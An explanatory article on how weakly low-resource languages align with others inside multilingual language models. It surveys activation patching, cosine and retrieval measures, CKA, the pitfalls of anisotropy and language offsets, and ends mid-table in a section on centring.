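# Weak cross-lingual alignment of low-resource languages inside language models

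## The shared concept space and what counts as a low-resource language

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained to predict text in many languages, usually on data that contains far more English than any other language. Such a model can often perform tasks in Polish or Hindi that it learned mostly in English. The usual explanation is that the model represents sentences with the same meaning by similar lists of numbers, whatever their language, especially in its middle layers. Researchers call the degree of this similarity cross-lingual alignment. (This is unrelated to "alignment" in AI safety, which means the match between a system's goals and what people want from it.) The region where translations have similar representations is called the shared concept space, and low-resource languages, which have little digital text, appear to fit into it poorly.

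### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is often one token, while a word from another language may fall into several: for Llama 2, a model from Meta, the French word "nuage" (cloud) begins with the token "nu". The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each layer adds something to every vector:

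$$v_{t,m} = v_{t,m-1} + g_m(v_{1,m-1},\, v_{2,m-1},\, \ldots,\, v_{t,m-1})$$

Here $v_{t,m}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $m$, and $g_m$ is the function layer $m$ computes. Its inputs are the hidden states of token $t$ and all earlier tokens, so the hidden state of a sentence's last token can contain information about the whole sentence. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

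Studies of alignment compare the hidden states between the first layer and the last. To get a single vector for a sentence, researchers take either the hidden state of its last token or the average of the hidden states of all its tokens.

### Three stages

Many researchers now divide the work of these layers into three stages. Early layers turn the input text into a representation of its meaning, middle layers do the task using representations that languages largely share, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language.

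Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) arrived at this picture in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* by giving models non-English questions and converting each layer's hidden states into words. The words were mostly non-English in the early layers, mostly English in the middle and mostly non-English again at the end. Researchers disagree about whether the middle layers really work in English or in something neutral for which English words are the nearest label. Zhao and colleagues then searched for neurons (single rows or columns of the weight matrices) that mattered for every document in a given language, and set them to zero. Removing about 0.13% of all neurons cut the average summarisation score of the model Vicuna in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37, while removing the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. When they switched off language-specific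 neurons in the early layers only, reading comprehension fell by 14% in the non-English languages and held steady in English, as would be expected if those layers process incoming foreign text. The borders between the stages are less certain than the stages themselves, because Zhao and colleagues tuned them on the Chinese part of the same reading test.

Other methods show a similar pattern. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, ran the same 1,000 questions in five languages through Llama 3 8B and plotted the hidden states. The languages formed separate clusters in the early layers, moved together in the middle layers and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, but Japanese and Korean never fully joined the others, although neither is short of text. Alignment therefore depends to some extent on a language's distance from English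 as well as on the amount of data. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) found that Aya 23 and Llama 3.1 switch into the output language in roughly the last four layers.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, studied models in which every layer has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They measured how differently the router treated a sentence and its English translation. The difference was large in the first and last layers and small in between. The exception was Bambara, a West African language that these models handle very badly. Its routing stayed far from that of English at every layer, as if its sentences never reached the shared space.

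### Activation patching

Similar vectors do not prove that the model uses the similarity. Two hidden states could lie close together while the later layers rely on the small part in which they differ. Settling this requires intervening on the hidden states, and the main evidence comes from an activation patching study by Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024). *Separating Tongue from Thought* reports their experiments, the first of which used Llama 2 7B.

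1. They gave the model a source prompt, which asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian after five worked examples, and recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token after a chosen layer.
2. They gave the model a target prompt with a different word and different languages: the French word for "lemon", into Chinese.
3. At the same layer of this second run they overwrote the last token's hidden state with the recorded one and let the remaining layers carry on as usual.
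4. They read off the probabilities of the possible next words: "book" or "lemon", in Italian or in Chinese.

Everything else in the second run stays the same, so any change in the output must come from the copied vector. Dumas and colleagues repeated the copy at each layer to see when each piece of information enters the vector. Copying at layers 0 to 11 changed nothing, and the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it produced "limone", the Italian for "lemon", so the copy had carried over the output language but not yet the concept. From about layer 17 it produced "libro", the Italian for "book". In this task, the model therefore determines the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues point out that this order does not hold in general, because a parallel study of how models recall facts found the reverse.

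Two explanations fit this result. The model may hold concept and language as separate pieces of information, so that "book" is the same item whatever the language. Or it may hold "German book" and "Italian book" as different items and know, for each pair of languages, how to get from one to the other. A second experiment separates the two. If a hidden state is a sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$, then averaging the hidden states for one concept over $k$ languages leaves the concept untouched:

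$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If concept and language are inseparable, the same average should be a blur that no later layer can use.

Dumas and colleagues averaged hidden states from five source prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. They took each state at the last token of the word to be translated and inserted the average at the matching place in the French-to-Chinese prompt, at a chosen layer and all later layers. The model produced the Chinese word for the source concept with high probability, higher than when they inserted the state from a single language pair. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their worked examples brought no improvement, so the benefit came from mixing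 languages. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, in which the languages whose word the model has mapped well outweigh those it has mapped badly. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

This is good evidence that a shared representation exists and that the model uses it, but it comes only from simple, drawable concepts and languages with plenty of text. Only $z_C$ is shared, and the sum can also include a language-specific part that keeps translations some distance apart, even when the model represents the meaning of both accurately.

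Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied the method to a wider set of nouns and to 26 training snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B. For most language pairs, inserting averaged concepts worked about as well as ordinary translation, or better, from early in training. However, some languages fitted the shared space better than others. Without patching, the model largely failed to translate words to or from Swahili and Welsh, which were missing from its training data. Cantonese was also missing, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it is close to Mandarin.

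### What "low-resource" means

The term "low-resource language" does not name a fixed group of languages, although researchers use it as if it did. The most widely used definitions disagree on well-known cases.

The most precise criterion comes from machine translation. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), which describes Meta's project (NLLB for short) to translate between some 200 languages, defines a language as low-resource if there are fewer than one million unique, publicly available translated sentence pairs between it and any other language in the set. The count includes pairs without English because many African languages, for instance, have more translations into French. By this rule 150 languages are low-resource. Language models learn mostly from plain text, which the rule doesn't measure, so some of its classifications look odd for them. For example,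 Swahili and Xhosa are classed as high-resource and Norwegian Bokmål as low-resource.

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes based on how much labelled and plain text each has. It counts labelled datasets (texts that people have annotated for some task) in two large catalogues, and uses the number of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for plain text.

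| Class | Name | Data | Examples | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some plain text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 8.93% |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Maltese, Irish | 0.76% |
| 3 | Rising Stars | much plain text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Cebuano, Hebrew | 1.13% |
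| 4 | Underdogs | much plain text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Hungarian, Korean | 0.72% |
| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% |

The two schemes rank some languages in opposite orders. Zulu and Maltese are in class 2 but count as high-resource for Costa-jussà and colleagues, while Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in class 3 but counts as low-resource. The classes are still in use. *Structural Silence* (2026), which deals with AI tools for speakers of under-represented languages, cites them and puts Bengali in an intermediate position, with poor support for tasks such as understanding code, though Bengali is high-resource under the NLLB rule. Körner and colleagues used a third standard, a language's share of the training data of the one model they studied. Their "low" languages are Estonian and Finnish, at about 1% each, and both are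 high-resource under the NLLB rule.

Loose use of the term "low-resource" can change what a study appears to find. In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) compare English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian with five "medium-to-low resource" languages (Hindi, Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi and Malayalam). Under the NLLB rule, Hindi, Indonesian and Catalan are high-resource, and only Marathi and Malayalam are low-resource. Using the model Gemma-2-2B, they measured the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point in the same direction) between the hidden states of English phrases and those of their translations. Across the intermediate layers, it mostly stayed above 0.8 for every language except Marathi and Malayalam. An average over all five "medium-to-low resource" languages would hide this difference, so a result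 about "low-resource languages" is hard to interpret without knowing which languages were included.

### Parallel sentences, and three ways to get a low score

Nearly every measurement of alignment requires parallel sentences, which are translations of one another in different languages. Because their content is the same, a difference between their hidden states should come from the language. Most studies in this field rely on FLORES-200, a collection of such sentences (a parallel corpus) that Costa-jussà and colleagues built to test translation systems. Bandarkar and colleagues, for example, used it to compare routing.

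FLORES-200 consists of 3,001 sentences, averaging about 21 words, from 842 articles in three English-language Wikimedia projects: Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage. Professional translators who were native speakers of the target language translated the sentences to cover 204 languages and varieties, in most cases directly from English. Separate reviewers scored a sample of each translation and sent the work back if it scored below 90%. Costa-jussà and colleagues published 2,009 of the sentences and keep the other 992 hidden for testing. Because every language has the same sentences, researchers can compare any two languages directly, such as Bambara and French, and no language gets easier topics than another. However, nearly all the text was first written in English, and some translations contain errors despite the checks.

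A low similarity score does not by itself show that a model has learned a language badly. Sin and colleagues' low scores for Marathi and Malayalam may mean that the model's hidden states carry less of the meaning in those languages, but they could also come from the test data. The phrases were short fragments, cut to a few tokens around a single English token, and machine translation systems produced the versions in other languages. Sin and colleagues warn that translation errors may have distorted the comparison, especially for languages with less data. If the Malayalam phrase has a different meaning, representing it accurately will lower the model's score. Cosine similarity also compares whole hidden states, including any part that marks the language, so it can drop even when the parts that encode the concept match perfectly.

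Scoring errors also affect languages with plenty of data. When Körner and colleagues checked French-to-English translations by hand, they found that the automatic scoring had marked "woman" as a wrong translation of "femme" because the word list expected "wife". Enough researchers speak French for someone to notice such a mistake, but in Malayalam or Bambara it is more likely to be taken for a fact about the model. The remedy for a low score depends on its cause. More training text would help a model that knows too little Malayalam. If the test translations are wrong, new ones would raise the score without any change to the model. If the measure is at fault, neither would help much.

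## Measuring similarity with parallel sentences

Researchers measure cross-lingual alignment by calculating how close the vectors of parallel sentences are after each layer. The similarity usually rises towards the middle layers and falls again near the end. Depending on how researchers form the sentence vectors, calculate closeness and choose a baseline, the same language can look well or badly aligned in the same model.

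### Turning a sentence into a vector

A sentence of $T$ tokens has $T$ hidden states after each layer, and its translation usually has a different number, so researchers cannot compare the two token by token. Instead, they usually compare the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. The model also uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next word, so that state does not represent only the sentence. The average gives every token equal weight, including the first few, whose hidden states contain almost nothing about the sentence.

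Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, therefore prefer an average in which later tokens count for more:

$$x_m = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, v_{t,m}, \qquad w_t = \frac{t}{1+2+\dots+T}$$

Here $v_{t,m}$ is again a token's hidden state, and $x_m$ is the sentence vector for layer $m$. In a sentence of four tokens, the first has a weight of 1/10 and the last has a weight of 4/10.

When Kargaran and colleagues repeated their measurements with Bible verses instead of FLORES-200 sentences, scores based on the last token became clearly worse at predicting how well a model handles a language, while scores based on the weighted average worsened less. They suspect that memorisation is the cause. In Dolma, the training text of the open model OLMo, documents containing exact Bible sentences were on average 92 times as common as documents containing FLORES sentences. If a model has memorised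 a verse, its last hidden state may mostly encode the next word.

### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The simplest measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Its average over many translated pairs can look high. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), Lopo, Habibi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on seven collections of parallel text. The average cosine between translations was 0.591 in the first layer, 0.922 in the middle layer and 0.375 in the last.

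A value of 0.922 seems to mean that translations are nearly identical in the middle layer. But hidden states in language models tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated sentences have a high cosine. Researchers call this anisotropy. To see how it distorts the scale, suppose that every sentence vector is the sum of a component $c$ that all sentences have in common and a distinctive component $d_i$ that is perpendicular to $c$ and has the same length $\lVert d\rVert$ for every sentence. For two unrelated sentences, whose distinctive components are perpendicular to each other, the cosine is

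$$\cos(c+d_i,\; c+d_j) = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

If $c$ is three times as long as the distinctive components, unrelated sentences have a cosine of 0.90. A sentence and its translation have a cosine of 0.95 if their distinctive components have a cosine of 0.5. The useful range is then 0.90 to 1, so a cosine of 0.922 would be a poor result.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, observed this crowding in models they had trained. They trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models, each on 200 billion tokens of text, about 80% English and 20% Finnish. The models differed only in the share of translated sentence pairs in that text (0, 1, 2 or 5%). They then calculated the cosine similarity between each of 2,000 news sentences and its translation after each of the 24 layers. As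 a baseline, they compared each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones.

The cosine between translations rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle layers and fell sharply after layer 22. The cosine between random pairs followed the same pattern, because the models had moved all sentences into a small region of the hidden-state space. Translations were still clearly closer to each other than random sentences were, but this was also true in an untrained model, which has learned neither language. Leino and Tiedemann suggest this is because translations share some tokens, such as those of names, and a token starts from the same vector in either language. A cosine between translations therefore needs two baselines, one from unrelated sentences and one from an untrained model.

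Anisotropy also affects comparisons between languages, because the crowding is stronger for some than for others. For each of 116 languages, Kargaran and colleagues calculated the average cosine between English sentences and their translations, and between English sentences and unrelated ones. Across languages, the two averages had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 7B (from Google) and 0.91 in Llama 1 7B. Ranking languages by raw cosine therefore largely ranks them by how close their sentences are to any English sentence. A language with a low cosine may still be well aligned if its unrelated sentences score much lower. In Sin and colleagues' comparison, Marathi and Malayalam mostly failed to reach 0.8, but this result is hard to interpret without the matching figure for unrelated phrases.

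### Retrieval accuracy and MEXA

Retrieval accuracy avoids the problem by replacing the absolute value with a ranking. Take $n$ sentences in one language, with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and their translations, with vectors $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine between $x_i$ and $y_j$. Retrieval accuracy is the share of sentences for which the true translation beats all other candidates:

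$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j\neq i} c_{ij}\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score stays the same if all cosines rise by the same amount, so crowding matters much less. A model with no information about meaning would score about $1/n$.

One distortion remains. Some sentences sit close to nearly everything, and such a "hub" in English can be the nearest neighbour of dozens of Swahili sentences at once. One remedy is to divide each cosine by the average cosine between the two sentences and their $k$ nearest neighbours in the other language:

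$$\text{margin}(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\cos(x,z) + \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{z\in N_k(y)}\cos(y,z)}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$ in the other language. A hub has a high average cosine with its neighbours, so the division lowers its score.

Kargaran and colleagues instead require the match to hold in both directions. Their MEXA score for a language, always measured against English, is

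$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij},\,c_{ji}\}\right)$$

MEXA counts an Urdu sentence only if its English translation is the closest English sentence to it and it is the closest Urdu sentence to that translation. If the cosines were random, each of $n$ translation pairs would meet both conditions with probability $1/(2n-1)$. With the 100 sentences that Kargaran and colleagues used, this is about 0.5%, and the probability of scoring at least 5% by chance is 0.00016. Even a very low MEXA score can therefore be evidence of some alignment.

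Kargaran and colleagues combine the scores of all layers into one number per language by taking either the mean or the maximum. Averaged over 116 languages, Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.40 with the mean and 0.65 with the maximum. The mean includes the first and last layers, where languages are far apart anyway, and it gives many low-resource languages scores near zero. The score also depends on the number of candidates, because finding the matching sentence is harder among 997 sentences than among 100. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same settings.

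### CKA and other comparisons of arrangement

Cosine and retrieval both ask whether a sentence lies close to its translation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the sentences of one language are arranged in relation to each other as their translations are. Put the $n$ sentence vectors of one language into the rows of a matrix $X$ and those of the translations into the same rows of a matrix $Y$, and subtract the average vector of each language from its rows. Linear CKA is

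$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is the same as

$$\sum_{i,j}\,(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$$

so it is large when two sentences that are similar in English are also similar in, say, Bengali. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

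Rotating all vectors of one language together, shifting them by the same vector or scaling them by the same factor does not change CKA. This makes CKA useful for comparing separately trained models, whose dimensions do not correspond. It also means that a high CKA does not show that translations have nearby vectors. For example, if every Bengali vector were the negative of its English counterpart, CKA would be 1 but the cosine similarity of every translation pair would be −1.

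CKA also needs a baseline, because it can be high for unrelated data when there are few sentences and many dimensions. For random vectors with $d$ independent dimensions, its value is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 997 sentences and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, that is about 0.8. Real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the actual baseline is lower and has to be measured. This is usually done by shuffling the rows of $Y$, so that each sentence is paired with the translation of a different one, and recalculating CKA. Only the difference between the true and shuffled scores is evidence of alignment.

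Leino and Tiedemann applied the same check to a related measure, projection weighted canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the dimensions in each language that correlate as strongly as possible across translations. With 20,000 sentence pairs, the score rose to about 0.7 in the middle layers, well above the scores for the shuffled pairs and the untrained model. This is much better evidence of a shared space than their cosines. All four models reached about the same peak, so adding translated text to the training data had hardly any effect on the final alignment. In all four, close to 60% of the neurons in layers 14 and 15 responded almost alike to Finnish and English. Translated text may have sped up the sharing early in training, and it slightly reduced the number of neurons that respond mainly to one language.

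Finnish made up a fifth of the training text, about 40 billion tokens, so the experiment tests the measures but provides little evidence about languages with hardly any text. It also covers only one language pair.

Another option is to compare the nearest neighbours of a sentence with those of its translation. Tezuka and Inoue took the five nearest neighbours of each sentence within its own language and counted how many sentences the two sets had in common, treating translations as the same sentence. For English paired with Italian, Dutch, Japanese and Korean, the overlap was highest in the middle layers of both Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. Measures of this kind often agree with retrieval, but the evidence is limited. Kargaran and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a close correlation between CKA and retrieval scores, but it covered only four languages.

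### How large the gap is

Liu and Niehues (2025) ran the broadest retrieval test, reported in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 997 FLORES-200 sentences in 35 languages. For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens and ranked the candidate translations by the margin score. They did this for all 1,190 ordered pairs of languages (35 × 34). Most pairs don't include English, so the result measures how well the languages align with each other and not only with English, which dominates training.

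Average retrieval accuracy stayed below 50% at every layer of both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. It peaked in the middle layers and was higher in Llama 3. Low-resource languages, which Liu and Niehues define by the NLLB rule, reached less than half the overall average. That average includes the low-resource languages, so the gap between them and the other languages is even larger.

These averages depend heavily on which languages they cover. For 20 languages including Welsh, Javanese, Swahili and Tagalog, Liu and Niehues report 39.1% for Llama 3 and 21.4% for Qwen 2.5, averaged over the layers. For nine languages with more text, including German, Czech, Japanese and Ukrainian, the figures are 51.5% and 36.5%. Qwen 2.5 scored 0% on many low-resource languages, which is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the models on an ordinary task in five high-resource languages hardly changed the 20-language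 figures.

The individual languages are easier to see in the results of Kargaran and colleagues, who tested nine models on more than 200 combinations of language and script. They publish the best layer's MEXA score multiplied by the model's accuracy on an English reading test. Dividing by that accuracy gives the approximate share of the 100 sentences that matched their English versions in both directions:

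| Language | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 98% | 95% |
| Urdu | 90% | 87% |
| Bengali | 89% | 68% |
| Telugu | 84% | 43% |
| Minangkabau (Latin script) | 61% | 78% |
| Sinhala | 61% | 30% |
| Zulu | 60% | 22% |
| Amharic | 52% | 5% |
| Bambara | 5% | 13% |
| Minangkabau (Arabic script) | 2% | 6% |

French scores about 100% in both models. With only 100 sentences, differences of up to about ten points may be due to chance, but most of the differences in the table are much larger.

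The low-resource label is a poor guide to how well a particular language is aligned, even if the group's average is low. Thai, Urdu, Telugu, Sinhala and Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra) are all low-resource under the NLLB rule, but their scores in Llama 3.1 8B range from 30% to 95%, except that Minangkabau in Arabic script scores 6%. Zulu counts as high-resource and scores 22%. Alignment also depends on the model. Amharic scores ten times as high in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models are similar in size and both score around 90% on the English reading test.

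Script also makes a large difference. The two Minangkabau rows contain the same sentences in different scripts, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 78% on the Latin version and 6% on the other. Standard Arabic shows the opposite pattern, scoring about 98% in Arabic script and 27% in Latin script. A model probably does best with the spelling most common in its training data, so a score applies only to a language in a given script.

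All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer open models may have narrowed the gap for languages such as Telugu and Sinhala, which were already partly aligned.

### Partial overlap across 31 languages

In *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) ran 997 FLORES-200 sentences in each of 31 languages (18 high-resource and 13 low-resource) through Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They describe the hidden-state space as a shared core, where the meanings of many languages overlap, surrounded by fragments from languages that the model only partly aligns.

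Their evidence for the resource gap is the average neuron-wise correlation. For each of the $d$ dimensions of the hidden state, they correlate its values across the sentences of one language with its values across the translations, and then average over the dimensions:

$$\text{ANC}(\ell,\ell') = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\text{corr}\!\left(x^{(i)},\,y^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ and $y^{(i)}$ are the values of dimension $i$ for the sentences in languages $\ell$ and $\ell'$. The correlation was strong for pairs of high-resource languages and weaker for pairs with a low-resource language. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the average correlation was above 0.5 for every group of pairs. In Aya Expanse, it was above 0.5 only for pairs of high-resource languages and pairs from the same region, although Aya Expanse is the one of the two models built specifically for multilingual use.

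The result may partly reflect how closely the languages are related. Languages of the same family or region also correlated more strongly, and 12 of the 18 high-resource languages are European, while six of the 13 low-resource ones belong to the Austronesian family of Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Wilie and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. Their list counts Cantonese as low-resource, yet Cantonese and Mandarin form the most strongly correlated pair in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This is not evidence that a low-resource language can align well if it has a close relative with plenty of text, because the sentences labelled as Cantonese in FLORES-200 are not Cantonese. Kargaran and colleagues removed them from their own tests for this reason.

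To put a number on the overlap, Wilie and colleagues propose the Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO) score, which they calculate in three steps.

1. For every sentence, they find the 10 nearest vectors among the sentences of all 31 languages. The bridge score $B_\ell$ of a language is the share of its sentences whose neighbours come from at least five other languages.
2. The reachability score $R_\ell$ is the share of the other 30 languages that appear at least once among the neighbours of any sentence in that language.
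3. The ILO score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high:

$$\text{ILO}_\ell = \frac{2\,B_\ell R_\ell}{B_\ell + R_\ell}$$

ILO is an imperfect measure of alignment because it counts neighbours from other languages even if they aren't translations. It therefore measures how thoroughly languages mix, not whether sentences with the same meaning are close together. Reachability is also easy to satisfy, since one sentence out of 997 is enough to connect two languages. If $R_\ell$ is close to 1, ILO is approximately $2B_\ell/(1+B_\ell)$, so a language in which only half the sentences have mixed neighbours still scores about 0.67. The absolute values also depend on the settings. With 20 neighbours and a threshold of 10 languages, the average falls by 0.1 to 0.15.

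Wilie and colleagues report ILO as an average over all 31 languages and use it mainly to track the effect of training a model on maths problems in a single language. This training lowered the score from about layer 4 onward in Llama 3.1 and layer 6 onward in Gemma 2, and freezing the first 12 layers prevented the drop. The score supports their claim that mixing is uneven across layers and easily disrupted by training. Their claim about low-resource languages depends on the neuron-wise correlations and on plots of the hidden states. In a plot of the middle layer of Aya Expanse, English and Russian overlapped with Indonesian, and Chinese with French. Low-resource languages also overlapped with others, often with neighbours from the same region, and some languages remained separate.

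### Where the measures disagree

Cosine similarity and retrieval accuracy can give opposite impressions of closely related models. Qwen2.5-0.5B has an average cosine of 0.922 between translations in its middle layer, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model in the same series, finds the right translation only about a fifth of the time. The two figures come from different languages and layers, but the most likely reason for the contrast is crowding, where even unrelated sentences have similar vectors.

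Marathi and Malayalam look better aligned when measured by retrieval than by the low cosines that Sin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma 2 9B, the MEXA scores of Kargaran and colleagues work out to about 89% for Marathi and 83% for Malayalam, level with Bengali and Telugu. The larger model probably knows both languages better, and MEXA was tested on professionally translated sentences, while the cosines were measured on machine-translated fragments. The low cosines alone do not show that these two languages are badly aligned.

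Retrieval scores can also be too high. In Llama 2 7B, the MEXA score is about 17% for Bambara and 4% for Thai, although the model is unlikely to have learned more Bambara than Thai. Bambara uses the Latin alphabet, so names in a Bambara sentence often consist of the same tokens as in English, and a few matching names may be enough to pick the right sentence out of 100. Kargaran and colleagues noticed that very low-resource languages in Latin script tend to score higher, and attributed this to how the models split text into tokens. The gap that Leino and Tiedemann found in an untrained model is consistent with this explanation. Part of the score of such languages may therefore have nothing to do with meaning.

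The clearest conflict is between two results for Llama 3 8B. About 96% of Korean sentences match their English versions under MEXA, which is close to the maximum. But when Tezuka and Inoue plotted the model's hidden states, Korean remained partly separate. They used different sentences and only the last token's hidden state. Both results can still be correct, because MEXA compares each Korean sentence only with English sentences. A Korean sentence can therefore have the right nearest neighbour in English even when all Korean sentences lie far from all English ones.

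*Can you map it to English?* (2025) therefore classes MEXA as a test of weak alignment. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) describes a stricter test, strong alignment, which adds sentences or words of the same language to the candidates. A Korean sentence passes only if its English translation is closer to it than every other Korean sentence is. If a language does well on the weak test and badly on the strong one, its vectors may differ from English vectors mainly by a constant shift, which researchers can try to remove by subtracting each language's average vector.

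## Language offsets and real differences in meaning

A model can arrange the sentences of two languages in exactly the same way but place them far apart in its hidden-state space if it adds a roughly constant vector, the language offset, to every sentence in a language. Cosine similarity can then be low even if the model represents the meanings equally well in both languages. Researchers can remove the offset by subtracting each language's average vector, which is called centring. Misalignment that remains after centring is better evidence of a real difference in meaning, but very few researchers have measured it for low-resource languages.

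### A worked example

Take a hidden-state space with only two dimensions, and two unrelated sentences. Their English vectors are (1,0) and (0,1). The other language has the same two points shifted by (3,3), so its vectors are (4,3) and (3,4). The first English sentence and its translation have a cosine of

$$\frac{1\cdot 4+0\cdot 3}{1\cdot 5}=0.8$$

The two unrelated sentences in the second language have a cosine of

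$$\frac{4\cdot 3+3\cdot 4}{5\cdot 5}=0.96$$

The mean of the English vectors is (0.5, 0.5) and the mean of the other language's vectors is (3.5, 3.5). Subtracting each language's own mean gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) in both languages.

| Pair | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence and its translation | 0.80 | 1 |
| Unrelated sentences, one in each language | 0.60 | −1 |
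| Unrelated sentences, both in the second language | 0.96 | −1 |
| Unrelated sentences, both in English | 0 | −1 |

Ordinary cross-language retrieval passes from the start, because a sentence's similarity to its translation (0.8) is higher than its similarity to the unrelated sentence in the other language (0.6). The strong test, which also compares sentences within a language, fails because the vector (4,3) is closer to the unrelated sentence (3,4) than to its own translation. The English sentences pass the strong test, so a researcher who searched only from English would miss the problem.

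Ordinary retrieval can also return the wrong sentence. If the shift is (3,0) instead of (3,3), the translation of the English sentence at (0,1) is at (3,1). Its cosine similarity is 0.32 with the correct English sentence and 0.95 with the wrong one.

Centring works because the mean contains the offset. If a sentence vector is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and an offset $z_\ell$, the mean over many sentences is $\bar z_C + z_\ell$, and

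$$(z_C+z_\ell)-(\bar z_C+z_\ell)=z_C-\bar z_C$$

After centring, the result no longer depends on the language, provided that the average meaning $\bar z_C$ is the same in both languages, as it is for parallel sentences. If researchers take the means from unrelated texts, such as each language's Wikipedia, centring also subtracts any difference in topics.

How much harm an offset does depends on its size. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, analyse an idealised space in which the offsets have dimensions of their own. Every concept vector has length 1 and every offset $u_\ell$ has length $r$. Their formula for the cosine implies that a sentence about concept $c$ in language $\ell$ is closer to its translation in language $m$ than to a sentence about concept $d$ in its own language only if

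$$1-\cos(z_c,z_d) \;>\; r^2\,\bigl(1-\cos(u_\ell,u_m)\bigr)$$

To pass the strong test, two concepts must differ by more than the two languages' offsets do. Sentences with similar meanings are therefore the first to fail, and languages with unusual offsets fail more often.

Bafna and colleagues also prove that the number of extra dimensions a model needs to keep languages apart grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 would be enough for 7,000 languages. Current models have thousands of dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to explain why low-resource languages align poorly with other languages.

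### Centring in early multilingual models

In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) tested centring on Google's mBERT and Meta's XLM-R. Both are encoders, which learn to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text. They calculated each language's mean vector from Wikipedia sentences and subtracted it from that language's sentence vectors. They then measured retrieval accuracy on 3,000 parallel sentences in six languages, all with plenty of text. For comparison, they fitted a linear map from each language to English on 500 to 3,000 other sentence pairs.

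| Sentence vectors | mBERT | XLM-R |
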